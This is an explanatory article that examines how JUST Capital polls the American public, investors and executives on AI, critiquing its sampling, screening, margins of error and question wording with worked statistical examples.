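# How JUST Capital polls the American public, investors and executives on AI

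## What JUST Capital is and which surveys it runs on AI

JUST Capital is a US nonprofit that asks Americans how large companies should behave and then ranks companies against their answers. The hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones founded it in 2014. Zillman (2018) called him the founder in *Slowly But Surely, Americans Are Softening Their Negative Impression of Business*, as did JUST Capital when it launched its *National AI Monitor* in September 2026. The founding year comes from JUST Capital's first full report on AI, *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025). Jones sits on the board, and Verizon chief executive Dan Schulman chairs it.

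In the methodology for its 2026 rankings, JUST Capital (2026) defined a just company as one committed to "doing right by" its workers, customers, shareholders, the community, the environment and the business itself. That definition alone would hardly distinguish one company from another, so JUST Capital scores companies on 17 narrower issues, such as paying a living wage, protecting customers' privacy or reducing pollution. It draws these issues from the public's answers to open-ended questions. A yearly survey then measures how much each issue matters to people, which determines its weight in a company's score. The first rankings, in 2016, compared companies within industries. An overall list followed in 2017, and the 2026 edition covered 933 of the largest listed US companies.

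The public sets the priorities but does not grade the companies. Martin Whittaker, JUST Capital's chief executive, and Alison Omens, then its chief strategy officer, explained in *Why surveying the American public can help us change capitalism* (2020) that the organization rarely uses polls to assess whether corporate practices work. They conceded that polling "isn't a perfect science" and said that measuring companies was messy too, since analysts often have to rely on proxies and estimates.

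On October 28, 2025, JUST Capital released the first results of a survey meant to find out what employees, consumers, communities and investors expect of companies that deploy AI (JUST Capital, 2025). It promised to repeat the survey every quarter and to add business leaders. In announcing the second round, *New Research Reveals How Public Expectations on AI Are Shifting* (2026), JUST Capital said that business leaders had no common framework defining responsible use of AI and that the polling was meant to help supply one. Its existing ranking could not do this because none of the ranking's 17 issues mentions AI. JUST Capital therefore applied its old method to AI, asking the public first and examining companies afterwards. By August 2026 it had checked public information on 1,002 companies for nine kinds of AI disclosure.

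JUST Capital's stated purpose is to demonstrate that just business is better business, and Whittaker regularly turns its survey results into advice for executives, most recently in the Fortune article *Americans worry capitalism won't work for them in the AI era* (Whittaker, November 17, 2026). That doesn't make the polls wrong, but it is a reason to look at the sample and the questions before the headline.

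### The surveys

JUST Capital now runs a monthly monitor and a growing number of one-off polls alongside the quarterly survey. It also has two annual surveys that began before its work on AI. Figures marked ± are the margins of error that JUST Capital published.

| Survey | Purpose | Partner | Fieldwork | Sample size | Type of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly AI survey | Compare what the public, investors and corporate leaders expect of companies that use AI | The Harris Poll, NewtonX, Gerson Lehrman Group | Four waves, September 2025 to July 2026 | Three separate samples per wave | Differs by audience |
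| AI priorities survey | Rank AI issues by their importance to the public | None named | March 12–16, 2026 | 2,012 adults | Non-probability |
| National AI Monitor | Track each month how people experience AI in their own lives | The Harris Poll | August 13–17 and September 30–October 2, 2026 | 1,008 and 1,010 adults | Harris online sample, ±3.5 and ±3.6 |
| Pause poll | Measure support for pausing or slowing AI development | Harris survey tool only | August 18, 2026 | 1,000 adults | Non-probability |
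| Poll of people aged 18 to 25 | Learn how young people expect AI to affect their work and lives | The Harris Poll | August 24–28, 2026 | 1,007 adults aged 18 to 25 | Harris online sample, ±3.1 |
| Snap poll on AI safety and China | Learn what Americans want from the US and China on AI | Harris survey tool only | September 14–15, 2026 | 2,000 adults | Opt-in panels |
| Americans' Views on Business (yearly) | Ask how well capitalism and large companies serve people | The Harris Poll (SSRS in 2025) | October 13–15, 2026 | 1,007 adults | Harris online sample, ±3.6 |
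| Weighting survey (yearly) | Set the issue weights for the rankings | SSRS | August 19–September 2, 2025 | 2,004 adults | Probability panel, ±2.0 |

The quarterly survey is designed to find gaps between the views of the public, investors and corporate leaders. JUST Capital defines "corporate leaders" as senior executives and board members at organizations with 500 or more employees. The monitor surveys only the public and covers their present experience with AI. When the monitor launched, JUST Capital argued that most research measured feelings about AI in the abstract, which gave company leaders little to act on. Fieldwork for the monitor's "September" edition began on September 30. Rutgers University runs a separate project with a similar name, the National AI Opinion Monitor, which produced *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026).

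Some of the single polls follow the news, and JUST Capital often publishes them with other material. It fielded the China poll shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, and released the results together with Wave 4 of the quarterly survey. A newsletter from that week, reprinted with JUST Capital's *36% of Recent Grads Would Use AI-Freed Time to Build Something* (2026), reports that 67% of Americans want the two countries to work together on AI safety. That figure comes from a September poll of 2,000 members of opt-in panels, not from Wave 4, for which Harris surveyed 1,000 adults in July.

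The poll of young people has a similar problem. JUST Capital's *Does Gen Z Feel Ready To Thrive In an AI-Powered Economy?* (2026) introduces the respondents as current students and recent graduates, but its method note describes them only as adults aged 18 to 25. It also reports that 47% of recent graduates worry about AI reducing their chances of an entry-level job, while Whittaker, in the newsletter, gave the 47% as a share of all 1,007 respondents. Both bases can be right only if everyone in the sample was a recent graduate.

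JUST Capital publishes some polls only in its newsletter. *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* breaks its result down by party and age, and *34% of Workers Say AI Has Increased Their Workload* reports that 10% of workers had a significant increase. Neither gives the sample size, the exact dates or how JUST Capital found the respondents, so the 10% could be 20 people or 100. A newsletter poll on data centers, with 47% opposed and 39% in favor, also omits these details. The results may be sound, but outsiders can't check them without this information.

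### Who does what

JUST Capital designs the research. Outside firms find the respondents, run the fieldwork or, in some cases, only provide the software.

SSRS (Social Science Research Solutions) has been JUST Capital's main survey partner since 2021 and ran the 2025 weighting survey on its own panel. The Harris Poll, a market research firm, has worked with JUST Capital since 2019. It handles the yearly open-ended questions that the 17 issues come from, the public part of the quarterly survey and much of the one-off polling.

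JUST Capital uses specialist firms to find investors and executives, who are harder to reach. NewtonX, which recruits professionals for business research, has been its partner for the investor sample since Wave 2 (JUST Capital, 2026). The Wave 1 investors came from a Robin Hood Foundation conference. Gerson Lehrman Group, which connects clients with experts, supplies the corporate leaders. In Wave 1 it only provided the participants, and JUST Capital ran the questionnaire itself on the Qualtrics survey platform.

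Harris conducted the monitor, the poll of young people and the 2026 Views on Business survey for JUST Capital, and each has a published error range. JUST Capital ran the pause poll itself with Harris's online tool, according to its *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). For the China poll, it used Harris Quest DIY, a self-service product. It stated for both polls that a theoretical sampling error cannot be calculated for such a sample.

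JUST Capital also ran the March priorities survey itself. The method note in JUST Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* (2026) has a bracketed placeholder, "age, gender, geography, etc.", instead of the list of weighting variables, which looks like an editing slip.

### Panels, weighting and sampling error

Online pollsters usually draw on a panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to take surveys. For a probability panel, the firm invites randomly chosen people or households, so nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of being asked. For an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up, so the poll can't reach anyone who hasn't joined.

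A hypothetical town has 10,000 adults, of whom 2,000 use AI every day. Half of the daily users (1,000 people) join an online survey site, as do one in eight of the other 8,000 adults (another 1,000). Half of the site's panel therefore uses AI daily, compared with a fifth of the town. Inviting more panel members to take a survey would not correct this, because they come from the same lopsided pool. A random sample of 500 people from the town register would include about 100 daily users, though it could also be skewed if some of those people do not reply.

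Pollsters commonly deal with an unrepresentative sample in two ways. They can set quotas during recruitment, as JUST Capital did for age, education and gender in the pause poll, or they can adjust the answers afterwards, which is called population weighting. For example, say a sample has 40 men and 60 women, but the population is evenly split. If 70% of the men and 50% of the women support a proposal, the raw result is 58%. Counting each man's answer 1.25 times and each woman's 0.83 times gives the correct result of 60%. Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster adjusts for. If the daily AI users in the town have the same mix of ages and sexes as their neighbors, they will still make up half the panel after weighting on age and sex.

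JUST Capital's documents also use "weighting" in a second sense, unrelated to the population weighting that changes how much each respondent counts. An issue weight is the share of a company's score that one issue carries. JUST Capital derives it from MaxDiff, an exercise in which people pick the most and least important items from short lists. In a hypothetical example from its methodology, the pay of the lowest-paid workers has a weight of 0.12 and pollution has a weight of 0.03, so pay counts four times as much as pollution. (The methodology mistakenly gives the ratio as "three times".)

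Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from asking some people instead of everyone. For a simple random sample of n people and a result near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n). With 1,000 people, the margin is 3.1 percentage points either way. If exactly half of the population supports a proposal, about 95 of every 100 such samples will show support between roughly 47% and 53%. The formula applies to random samples and does not account for badly worded questions or people who refuse to answer.

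Weighting a sample to match the population normally widens the margin of error, because some answers then count for more than others. Statisticians express the loss of precision as a design effect and multiply the margin by its square root. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults from a probability panel, the design effect was 1.67, which raised the margin from about 2.7 percentage points to 3.48.

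JUST Capital reports a margin of error of ±2.0 points for the SSRS weighting survey and states that this includes the design effect. That figure is hard to accept, because a simple random sample of 2,004 people would already have a margin of ±2.2 points before any weighting. SSRS also deliberately interviewed extra Hispanic and Black respondents, which usually requires more weighting afterwards. With a design effect like Annenberg's, the margin would be about ±2.8 points. The difference is small in practice, but the reported figure makes the survey look more precise.

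Harris reports a credible interval for its online samples instead of a margin of error. The two look alike, but a credible interval depends on a statistical model and not on random selection alone. Two of the 2026 surveys have 1,007 respondents each, but the interval is ±3.6 percentage points for the Views on Business survey and ±3.1 for the poll of people aged 18 to 25. The simple margin-of-error formula gives ±3.1 for that sample size, with no allowance for weighting. JUST Capital does not explain the difference, so the narrower interval is not a good reason to treat the second poll as more precise.

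### The 2026 change of partner

The Views on Business survey asks how well capitalism works for the average American and how large companies are doing. In 2025, the same 2,004 members of the SSRS panel answered both this survey and the weighting survey. In October 2026, JUST Capital moved the Views on Business questions to Harris, which surveyed 1,007 adults online. The published notes on the move cover only these questions, so they don't establish whether the weighting survey moved too.

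JUST Capital's *Americans' Views on Business 2026* (2026) gives only 2026 results for whether companies are going in the right direction and how well they are performing. It omits the trends for both because the partner and the sample size had changed. It shows other trends with a dotted line between 2025 and 2026, and notes under the charts where the wording had changed.

The new source of respondents is a bigger problem than the smaller sample. Even if both surveys had been simple random samples, a change between 2,004 people in one year and 1,007 in the next would need to exceed about 3.8 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. The new source, however, can shift an answer by an unknown amount in either direction. SSRS offered the questionnaire in Spanish and, according to JUST Capital, interviewed people without internet access by telephone. The reported count of devices, 610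 computers and 1,394 mobile devices, already adds up to 2,004, so it is unclear how any telephone interviews were counted. If a result rose from 40% to 45%, the public might have changed its mind, or Harris might have reached different people. Asking both samples the same questions in the same month would help to tell these apart, but JUST Capital reports no such test.

Withholding the two trends was therefore right, but the same reason applies to every other question in the survey. JUST Capital wrote in its summary that the share of Americans who see shareholders as companies' top priority "has returned to 54%" in 2026, after employees had gained ground between 2019 and 2020. That comparison spans the change of partner and includes years before SSRS was involved. The dotted line on the charts serves as a warning, but the summary reports the trend without one.

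## Checking who was asked: the public, investor and executive samples

The Harris Poll has surveyed the public in every wave of the quarterly AI survey, whereas Views on Business changed pollsters. But after Wave 1, JUST Capital stopped polling adults who neither use AI nor have any interest in it, and it started using a new source of investors. Much of the growth in optimism it has reported appeared between Waves 1 and 2, when it made both changes.

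### The four waves

| Wave | Public (The Harris Poll) | Investors | Corporate leaders (Gerson Lehrman Group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1, September–November 2025 | 2,052 adults | 98 attendees of a Robin Hood Foundation conference | 111, including 91 from the C-suite |
| Wave 2, January 2026 | 1,000 adults who use AI or have some interest in it | 100 from NewtonX | 103, including 84 from the C-suite |
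| Wave 3, April 2026 | 1,000 adults who use AI or have some interest in it | 102 from NewtonX | 105, including 75 from the C-suite |
| Wave 4, July 2026 | 1,000 adults, screening not stated | 128 from NewtonX | 104, including 66 from the C-suite |

C-suite executives, such as chief executives and chief financial officers, made up 82% of the corporate leaders in Wave 1 but 63% in Wave 4. The rest were board members and other senior executives. A board member sees less of a company's daily use of AI than its chief technology officer does, so this change in the sample could shift the results between waves even if no one's views changed.

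These surveys use the term "investor" loosely. The Wave 1 investors had registered for a conference run by the Robin Hood Foundation, a New York anti-poverty charity that Paul Tudor Jones also helped to found. JUST Capital counted only 56 of the 98 as institutional investors, who invest on behalf of organizations such as pension funds. The rest were analysts or had other jobs. Of the 100 people NewtonX supplied for Wave 2, 52 were portfolio managers or directors. The proportion was similar in Wave 3. JUST Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) gives the Wave 3 sample as 102 investors in the main text but 101 in the method note.

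### What the screening did to the public's answers

Waves 2 and 3 included only people who used AI, privately or at work, or had some interest in using it or learning about it. The share of people approached who passed this screening question (the incidence rate) was 72% in January and 80% in April.

In each wave JUST Capital asked whether AI would be a net positive or a net negative for society within five years. The positive share of the public rose from 58% to 66% and then to 70%. But the 58% describes all adults, while the later figures leave out the people with the least interest in AI. To compare Wave 2 with Wave 1, one needs to know what share of the excluded people, x, would have given a positive answer. If opinion had not changed at all since Wave 1, then:

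0.72 × 66 + 0.28 × x = 58

This gives x ≈ 37%. If 37% of the excluded people were positive about AI, the whole eight-point rise came from the screening. If only 20% were positive, the figure for all adults would be 53%, and optimism fell. If half were positive, optimism rose by three or four points.

JUST Capital disclosed the new screening in a footnote to its Wave 2 report, *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026), and asked readers to treat changes among the public as "directional shifts in sentiment, not precise statistical trends". That is good practice, but even the direction of these changes is uncertain.

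For Wave 3, the same calculation (0.80 × 70 + 0.20 × x = 58) gives x = 10%. It is harder to believe that so few of the excluded people were positive, so optimism probably rose somewhat between October and April. If 20% to 37% of them were positive, the figure for all adults would be 60% to 63%, a rise of two to five points instead of twelve.

These figures are approximate because the incidence rate describes the people Harris approached online, who may be keener on AI than the public as a whole. If they are, the group screened out is larger than these figures assume.

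Two more questions from the same waves help to separate the effect of the screening from real change:

| Public's expectation | Wave 1, all adults | Wave 2, screened | Wave 3, screened | Positive share of excluded people that would mean no change since Wave 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be a net positive for society | 58% | 66% | 70% | 37% in Wave 2, 10% in Wave 3 |
| AI will be good for worker productivity | 47% | 60% | 56% | 14% in Wave 2, 11% in Wave 3 |
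| AI will be good for job satisfaction | 36% | 49% | 50% | 3% in Wave 2, impossible in Wave 3 |

The screening can't explain the whole rise in the share of people who expected job satisfaction to improve. In April, 50% of those admitted expected an improvement. Even if none of the excluded people did, that would still be 40% of everyone approached, compared with 36% in Wave 1.

Waves 2 and 3 are easier to compare with each other because they used the same screening question, and the growth between them is much weaker. Expectations for productivity fell by four points, and those for job satisfaction rose by one. The four-point rise on AI's effect on society falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. JUST Capital wrote that views on productivity and job satisfaction had improved sharply "since Spring 2026", by 9 and 14 points, but it had mistakenly used the autumn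 figures, 47% and 36%, as the spring ones.

Screening also distorts results from a single wave. In Wave 2, JUST Capital reported that only 2% of the public had no interest in using or learning about AI. But the survey had already screened out anyone who neither used AI nor had an interest in it, so the 2% could only be people who used AI without being interested in it. Including the 28% who were screened out, about 29% of the people approached had no interest. In Wave 3, 72% of respondents used AI privately, which is about 58% of the people approached.

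An unchanged result may also hide a change. In both Wave 1 and Wave 2, 57% of the public expected AI to worsen unemployment. If 70% of the excluded people expected the same, the figure for all adults would have risen to about 61%.

### How the caveat got lost

When JUST Capital announced Wave 2, it listed "AI optimism is growing" as the first key change. It described the sample as 1,000 American adults and did not mention the screening. Stephanie Mehta, who heads the publisher of Inc. and Fast Company, received the results exclusively and reported the 66% as "up eight points" from the previous fall.

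By Wave 3, JUST Capital had dropped the footnote. The method note still gave the screening criteria and the incidence rate, but in the main text JUST Capital called the rise from 58% to 70% "the most consistent positive trend in the survey" and described the public as catching up with business leaders and investors. Its announcement, *The American Public, Investors, and Corporate Leaders Disagree on How AI-Driven Gains* (2026), also reported a rise in optimism about economic growth, from 47% to 59%, without a caveat. Gallup (2026), by contrast, found that Americans had become less positive about AI that year.

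It is unclear whether JUST Capital kept the screening for Wave 4. JUST Capital's *AI Safety Outranks Competitiveness as Top Concern Among American Public, Investors* (2026) describes 1,000 adults "aligned to population benchmarks" and gives no screening criteria, incidence rate or credible interval. JUST Capital used the same phrase for the screened samples in Waves 2 and 3, so the phrase doesn't show whether the Wave 4 sample was screened. The Wave 4 figures for the public can't be reliably added to the trend until JUST Capital publishes the criteria.

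### Testing the investors and corporate leaders

With about 100 people in each group, a handful of different answers can look like a trend. A standard test asks how large a change would have to be before chance became an unlikely explanation. For two random samples of n₁ and n₂ people, with a combined share p giving a certain answer, the change must exceed

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

to be significant at the usual 5% level. If opinion had not moved, chance would produce a change that large in only about 5 of 100 comparisons. These samples are not random, so the test is generous to them. A change that fails it is weak evidence, but one that passes may still have come from recruiting different people.

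| Reported change | Earlier wave | Wave 3 | Change needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors who see AI as a net positive for society | 94% of 100 | 76% of 102 | 10 points | Exceeds chance |
| Investors who expect large-scale job losses | 10% of 100 | 20% of 102 | 10 points | Borderline |
| Leaders who expect large-scale job losses | 13% of 103 | 22% of 105 | 10 points | Falls short |
| Leaders who favor spending over 5% of AI investment on displaced workers | 9% of 111 | 17% of 105 | 9 points | Falls short |
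| Investors who expect AI to harm the environment | 49% of 100 | 57% of 102 | 14 points | Falls short |

The fall in investors' optimism is the clearest change in the table, and both samples came from NewtonX. JUST Capital suggested that investors had become more aware of safety failures, workforce disruption and cost overruns. That is possible, but the 94% may also have been unusually high, since the Wave 1 figure was 80%.

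The earlier rise from 80% to 94% is also larger than chance would likely produce, but it compares conference guests with people recruited by NewtonX. JUST Capital noted the different sources in a footnote but still listed an "acceleration of enthusiasm" among its key findings. Investors may have become more enthusiastic, or NewtonX may have recruited investors who already were, and a significance test can't distinguish between these explanations.

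JUST Capital emphasized corporate leaders' growing fear of job losses. It wrote in the Wave 3 report that the share of leaders with this fear had "jumped 70%", and repeated the rise from 13% to 22% in its newsletter. Those percentages represent 13 leaders in January and 23 in April. If leaders' views had not changed, a difference at least this large would still appear in about 8 of 100 comparisons. When JUST Capital released Wave 4, it reported that predictions of large-scale job losses had declined over the past year, but did not say in which audience.

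Whether the result on displaced workers is statistically significant depends on a single respondent. JUST Capital gives the Wave 1 share as 9% in one part of its report and 8% in another, which means 10 or 9 of the 111 leaders. The rise to 17% is just significant at the 5% level if the number was 9, but not if it was 10. In the announcement, the share "more than doubled" from 9% to 17%, but that is slightly less than double.

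JUST Capital also used different baseline waves for investors and leaders when it reported rising concern about the environment. It compared the 57% of investors and 47% of leaders who expected harm in Wave 3 with 49% and 34% "in previous waves", but the investor figure comes from Wave 2 and the leader figure from Wave 1. Investors' concern was about the same in Wave 3 as in Wave 1, when it was 56%. Leaders' concern rose to 55% in Wave 2, a larger increase than chance would explain, and then fell in Wave 3.

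Among 40 comparisons in which opinion has not changed, about two will pass the 5% test by chance. A report that covers dozens of questions and highlights the largest changes will probably include a few of these chance results.

Other changes are too large to be chance but unlikely to reflect real changes in the companies. For example, the share of leaders reporting measurable gains in customer satisfaction from AI fell from 52% in January to 27% in April. Companies do not usually lose measured gains within three months. More likely, Gerson Lehrman Group supplied a different mix of executives, or the leaders understood the question differently.

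### Why these samples can't stand for all investors or executives

JUST Capital did not draw its investor or executive samples at random from the full populations. Its Wave 1 investors had registered for one charity's conference and then chosen to answer a survey, so the sample excluded investors who weren't interested in the event.

An expert network has a similar limitation. Its members have agreed to sell their knowledge to clients, usually by the hour, so it probably misses executives who are too busy, don't need the money or work for companies that forbid outside consulting. JUST Capital describes population weighting only for the public. Its notes give a minimum company size of 500 employees for the leaders but no breakdown by industry or size, so readers couldn't tell if one wave included more software executives than the next.

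JUST Capital also chose its corporate leaders because they make strategic decisions about AI in their organizations. Many are therefore judging a technology they are responsible for introducing, which may help explain why at least 90% of the leaders called AI a net positive in each of the first three waves. Executives with no part in those decisions might be less enthusiastic, but the survey excludes them.

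Specialist recruiters are still a reasonable choice for this kind of research. Hardly any senior executives would appear in a general poll of 1,000 adults, and selecting them randomly would be slow and expensive. A sample of 100 can also show large differences between groups. In Wave 3, 58% of the public but only 17% of leaders wanted companies to spend more than 5% of their AI investment on displaced workers. For 105 randomly chosen leaders, the margin of error would be at most ±9.6 points, far less than the 41-point gap. The public's figure also barely moved when JUST Capital introduced the screening. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, but the evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence for the reported rise among leaders.

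### Credible intervals and opt-in panels

For Wave 2, JUST Capital reported a credible interval of ±2.5 percentage points for 1,000 people. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of ±3.1 points, and reaching ±2.5 would take about 1,540 people. Wave 3 had the same pollster and number of respondents, but its reported interval was ±3 points. For its monthly monitor, JUST Capital reported ±3.6 points with 1,010 people.

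Other pollsters' margins also make ±2.5 look too narrow. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) has a margin of ±2.8 points for 1,690 people, and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* has ±4.2 for 1,007 likely voters. A statistical model can produce a narrower interval if it draws on reliable outside information, but JUST Capital has not published the model behind these intervals. It is safest to treat the Wave 2 result as no more precise than a random sample would be, with a margin of at least ±3.1 points.

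JUST Capital's pause poll has no theoretical sampling error, while the quarterly survey gives credible intervals. These are different measures, so the two don't strictly contradict each other, but a reader who sees "±3" is unlikely to notice the distinction.

In a 2012 statement, the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for US pollsters, warned that credibility intervals rest on assumptions that may be difficult to check, and that the public should not rely on them as it would on a margin of sampling error. An interval calculated as if the sample were representative leaves out any error from surveying an unrepresentative group.

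That error can be considerable. In 2023, Andrew Mercer and Arnold Lau of Pew Research Center compared three opt-in samples with three probability panels on 28 questions for which they had reliable outside figures. After weighting, the opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability panels by 2.6. The opt-in errors were especially large for adults under 30 and Hispanic adults, which is a reason for caution about the ±3.1 points that JUST Capital reported for its poll of people aged 18 to 25. However, Mercer and Lau mostly checked facts about people's lives, so their averages don't necessarily apply to opinions about AI.

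There is also good evidence that careful adjustment can correct a very unrepresentative sample. Wei Wang, David Rothschild, Sharad Goel and Andrew Gelman polled Xbox users before the 2012 presidential election and published the results in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (2015). Of their respondents, 93% were men and 65% were aged 18 to 29. They divided the respondents into thousands of small groups, estimated each group's voting intentions with a statistical model and combined the estimates, weighting each group by its share of the electorate. Their forecasts were in line with those of leading poll analysts.

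The Xbox researchers had hundreds of thousands of respondents and adjusted for party identification and past vote, both of which predict voting very well. The comparable trait for opinions about AI is how much people use it. In the pause poll, JUST Capital set quotas for age, education and gender and weighted for party identification and race or ethnicity, but did not mention adjusting for AI use. Support for a pause was 78% among people who used AI every day or a few times a week, and lower among less frequent users. If the panel contained too many frequent users, the headline figure of 72% would overstate the public's support.

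## Checking what was asked: wording, answer options and comparisons with other polls

Small changes to a question can greatly change a poll's results, even with a perfectly drawn sample. JUST Capital's reports on the quarterly AI survey and the pause poll print chart titles and summaries instead of a questionnaire, so readers can't check the order of the questions or, in most cases, the full list of answer options. Pew Research Center prints each question with its answer options and notes which ones it rotated.

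In September 2025, about three weeks before Harris began surveying the public for Wave 1, JUST Capital held six focus groups with 36 Americans. Participants had to know something about AI and have used it, so people without that experience had no chance to point out confusing questions or missing concerns. JUST Capital also interviewed eight executives after the survey of corporate leaders had begun. Those interviews can help explain the leaders' answers, but they came too late to shape the questions.

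### Net positive or net negative

In Wave 1, 58% of the public expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years and 42% a net negative. These add up to 100%, so the results include no one who expected equal amounts of good and harm or who didn't know. Either the survey didn't offer those answers or JUST Capital left them out.

Pollsters who do offer them get much more negative answers about AI. Pew asked 5,119 adults about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Gallup asked whether AI does more good or more harm, without mentioning a future date (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026).

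| Poll | Period | Positive | Negative | Equal or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUST Capital, Wave 1 (all adults) | Next five years | 58% | 42% | None reported |
| JUST Capital, Wave 3 (AI users and the interested) | Next five years | 70% | 30%, by subtraction | None reported |
| Pew, February 2026 | Next 20 years | 16% | 40% | 31% equal, 13% not sure |
| Gallup, 2026 | Present | 9% | 39% | 52% equal |

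The missing middle option explains much of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. Suppose Pew had made the 44% in its last column choose a side, and a share y of them had chosen "positive". To match JUST Capital's Wave 1 result:

16 + 0.44 × y = 58

This gives y ≈ 95%, so nearly everyone without a clear view would have to lean positive, although those with a clear view lean negative by more than two to one. Gallup's figures give 94%. Even if everyone without a clear view leaned positive, the total would not reach the 70% of Wave 3. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence poll results*, 24% chose a positive effect on American society and 44% a negative one. Adding everyone who answered "no real impact" or "don't know" to the positive side would still give only 56%.

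The time frame may explain some of the remaining difference. In JUST Capital's monitor, people are less positive about the next few years than about their experience so far, so a question about 20 years could draw more pessimistic answers than one about five. But Gallup asked about the present and found even fewer optimists than Pew.

The Wave 3 sample also left out people with no interest in AI, which probably raised the positive share by seven to ten points. In Pew's survey, 51% of adults had never used a chatbot. If Pew's undecided respondents had split evenly, 38% would have been positive. Adding ten points for the screening still leaves a gap of more than 20 points between the two polls, which could come from the time frame, how Harris recruits people or the questions that came before this one.

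Answers to JUST Capital's other questions are also less optimistic. In Wave 3, it asked the same members of the public whether companies' use of AI benefits or harms particular groups. While 72% thought it benefited shareholders, only 42% thought it benefited communities and 32% thought it benefited workers. In its August poll of people aged 18 to 25, 32% expected AI to do the country more good than harm, 42% expected more harm than good, and about a quarter gave another answer.

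A forced choice is still useful because it shows which way ambivalent people lean and makes audiences easy to compare. In Wave 3, 90% of corporate leaders and 70% of the public chose "net positive", which is good evidence that leaders are more optimistic. Because the 70% may include ambivalent people, it is poor evidence that this share of Americans have made up their minds in AI's favor.

### Concern about safety, jobs and competition

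JUST Capital asks all three audiences to rate their concern about several AI issues from 1 to 10, and counts only answers of 8, 9 or 10 as high concern.

| Issue | Investors, Waves 1, 2 and 3 | Public, Waves 1 and 2 | Corporate leaders, Waves 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 62%, 50%, 62% | 53%, 47% | 46%, 52% |
| Social stability | 58%, 38%, 55% | 48%, 43% | 41%, 35% |
| US competitiveness | 32%, 18%, 20% | 35%, 27% | 26%, 32% |

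JUST Capital added environmental harm in Wave 2, when 40% of investors, 36% of the public and 43% of leaders were highly concerned about it. By Wave 3 the share was 35% among investors and 41% among the public. (JUST Capital printed the investors' five-point fall as 15 points.)

The cutoff can make small changes look large. If 12 of 100 investors lowered their answer from 8 to 7, the share reported as highly concerned would drop from 62% to 50%, while the average answer would fall by only about a tenth of a point. The cutoff can also hide concern just below it, since a group in which everyone answers 7 would be reported as having no high concern. Publishing the averages alongside the percentages would solve both problems.

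Investors worried less about social stability in Wave 2 than in Wave 1, and JUST Capital suggested that their growing confidence in AI's economic benefits might explain the change. When the worry returned in Wave 3, JUST Capital pointed to several widely reported safety events. A simpler possibility is that it happened to reach an unusually relaxed group of investors for Wave 2, in January. They were also far more likely than investors in Waves 1 and 3 to call AI a net positive.

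Safety and security came first for every audience in each of these waves, and JUST Capital's *AI Safety Outranks Competitiveness as Top Concern* (2026) reports that it still ranked above competitiveness in Wave 4. The definitions favor this result, because "safety and security" covers accidents, misuse and "other harmful consequences", which could include almost anything, while "competition and growth" covers only the fear that the US won't move fast enough to win the global AI race. Someone who badly wants the US to win but thinks it is comfortably ahead would give competition and growth a low score.

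Other polls still suggest that the order is right. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters wanted to keep America's lead in AI, but most chose safety when they had to pick one. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported a similar preference among registered voters in a Fox News poll. Gallup found that Americans favor both US progress in AI and rules to keep it safe. The low concern about competitiveness in JUST Capital's survey therefore shouldn't be read as indifference.

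### Ranking the safety risks

In a separate question, respondents rank safety risks, and JUST Capital reports the share who put each risk first or second. Wave 1 listed five risks. Investors and leaders mostly chose disinformation and malicious use. Only 12% of investors and 21% of leaders put loss of control in their top two.

The public's choices were more even, with its top four risks averaging about 43%. JUST Capital concluded that the public sees all the risks "as equally important or concerning". But the shares count each person's top two risks, so across all five risks they must add up to 200% and average 40%. Random rankings would produce nearly the same result. The top four shares also leave only about 28% for the fifth risk, so the public did not treat all five alike.

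A ranking doesn't measure how worried people are either. Someone who is very worried about all five risks and someone who has never thought about them both have to put two at the top. An even result may also come from people with strong but different priorities. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study in which participants rated 16 concerns. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control stood out, and most of the others clustered together. Ratings can show both how worried people are and how much the concerns differ, so they are the better format for the conclusion JUST Capital wanted to draw.

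In Wave 2, JUST Capital extended the list to seven by removing environmental impact and adding inaccurate outputs, data security breaches, poor data governance and "erosion of human oversight". Loss of control fell in the ranking, which JUST Capital thought might reflect "greater realism about near-term risks".

The new list is a more likely explanation. With seven risks instead of five, the average share falls from 40% to 29% even if nobody's views change. Erosion of human oversight is also close in meaning to loss of control, so some people may choose it instead. Suppose 40 of 100 people put loss of control in their top two, and half of them switch to erosion of human oversight when it is added. Loss of control drops to 20%, although all 40 are as worried as before about humans losing control of AI. Counting everyone who put at least one of these two risks in their top two would show whether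 this had happened.

Concern about loss of control rose again in Wave 3, so if realism had caused the earlier fall, people would have had to become less realistic by April. A worry can also be common and still rank low on a list of seven, and polls that ask about this one directly find that it is common. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

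### Who is responsible, and how much to spend

In Wave 1, JUST Capital asked the public and corporate leaders to divide responsibility for safe AI among several groups by percentage. It concluded that both audiences wanted companies and governments to share the responsibility. This question format is likely to produce that result. If half the respondents gave all the responsibility to companies and the other half gave it all to government, the average would be an even split that nobody had chosen. The Wave 4 finding that the public holds AI developers and the companies that use their products almost equally responsible calls for similar caution, because people may have weighed the two and found them equal or may not have distinguished between them.

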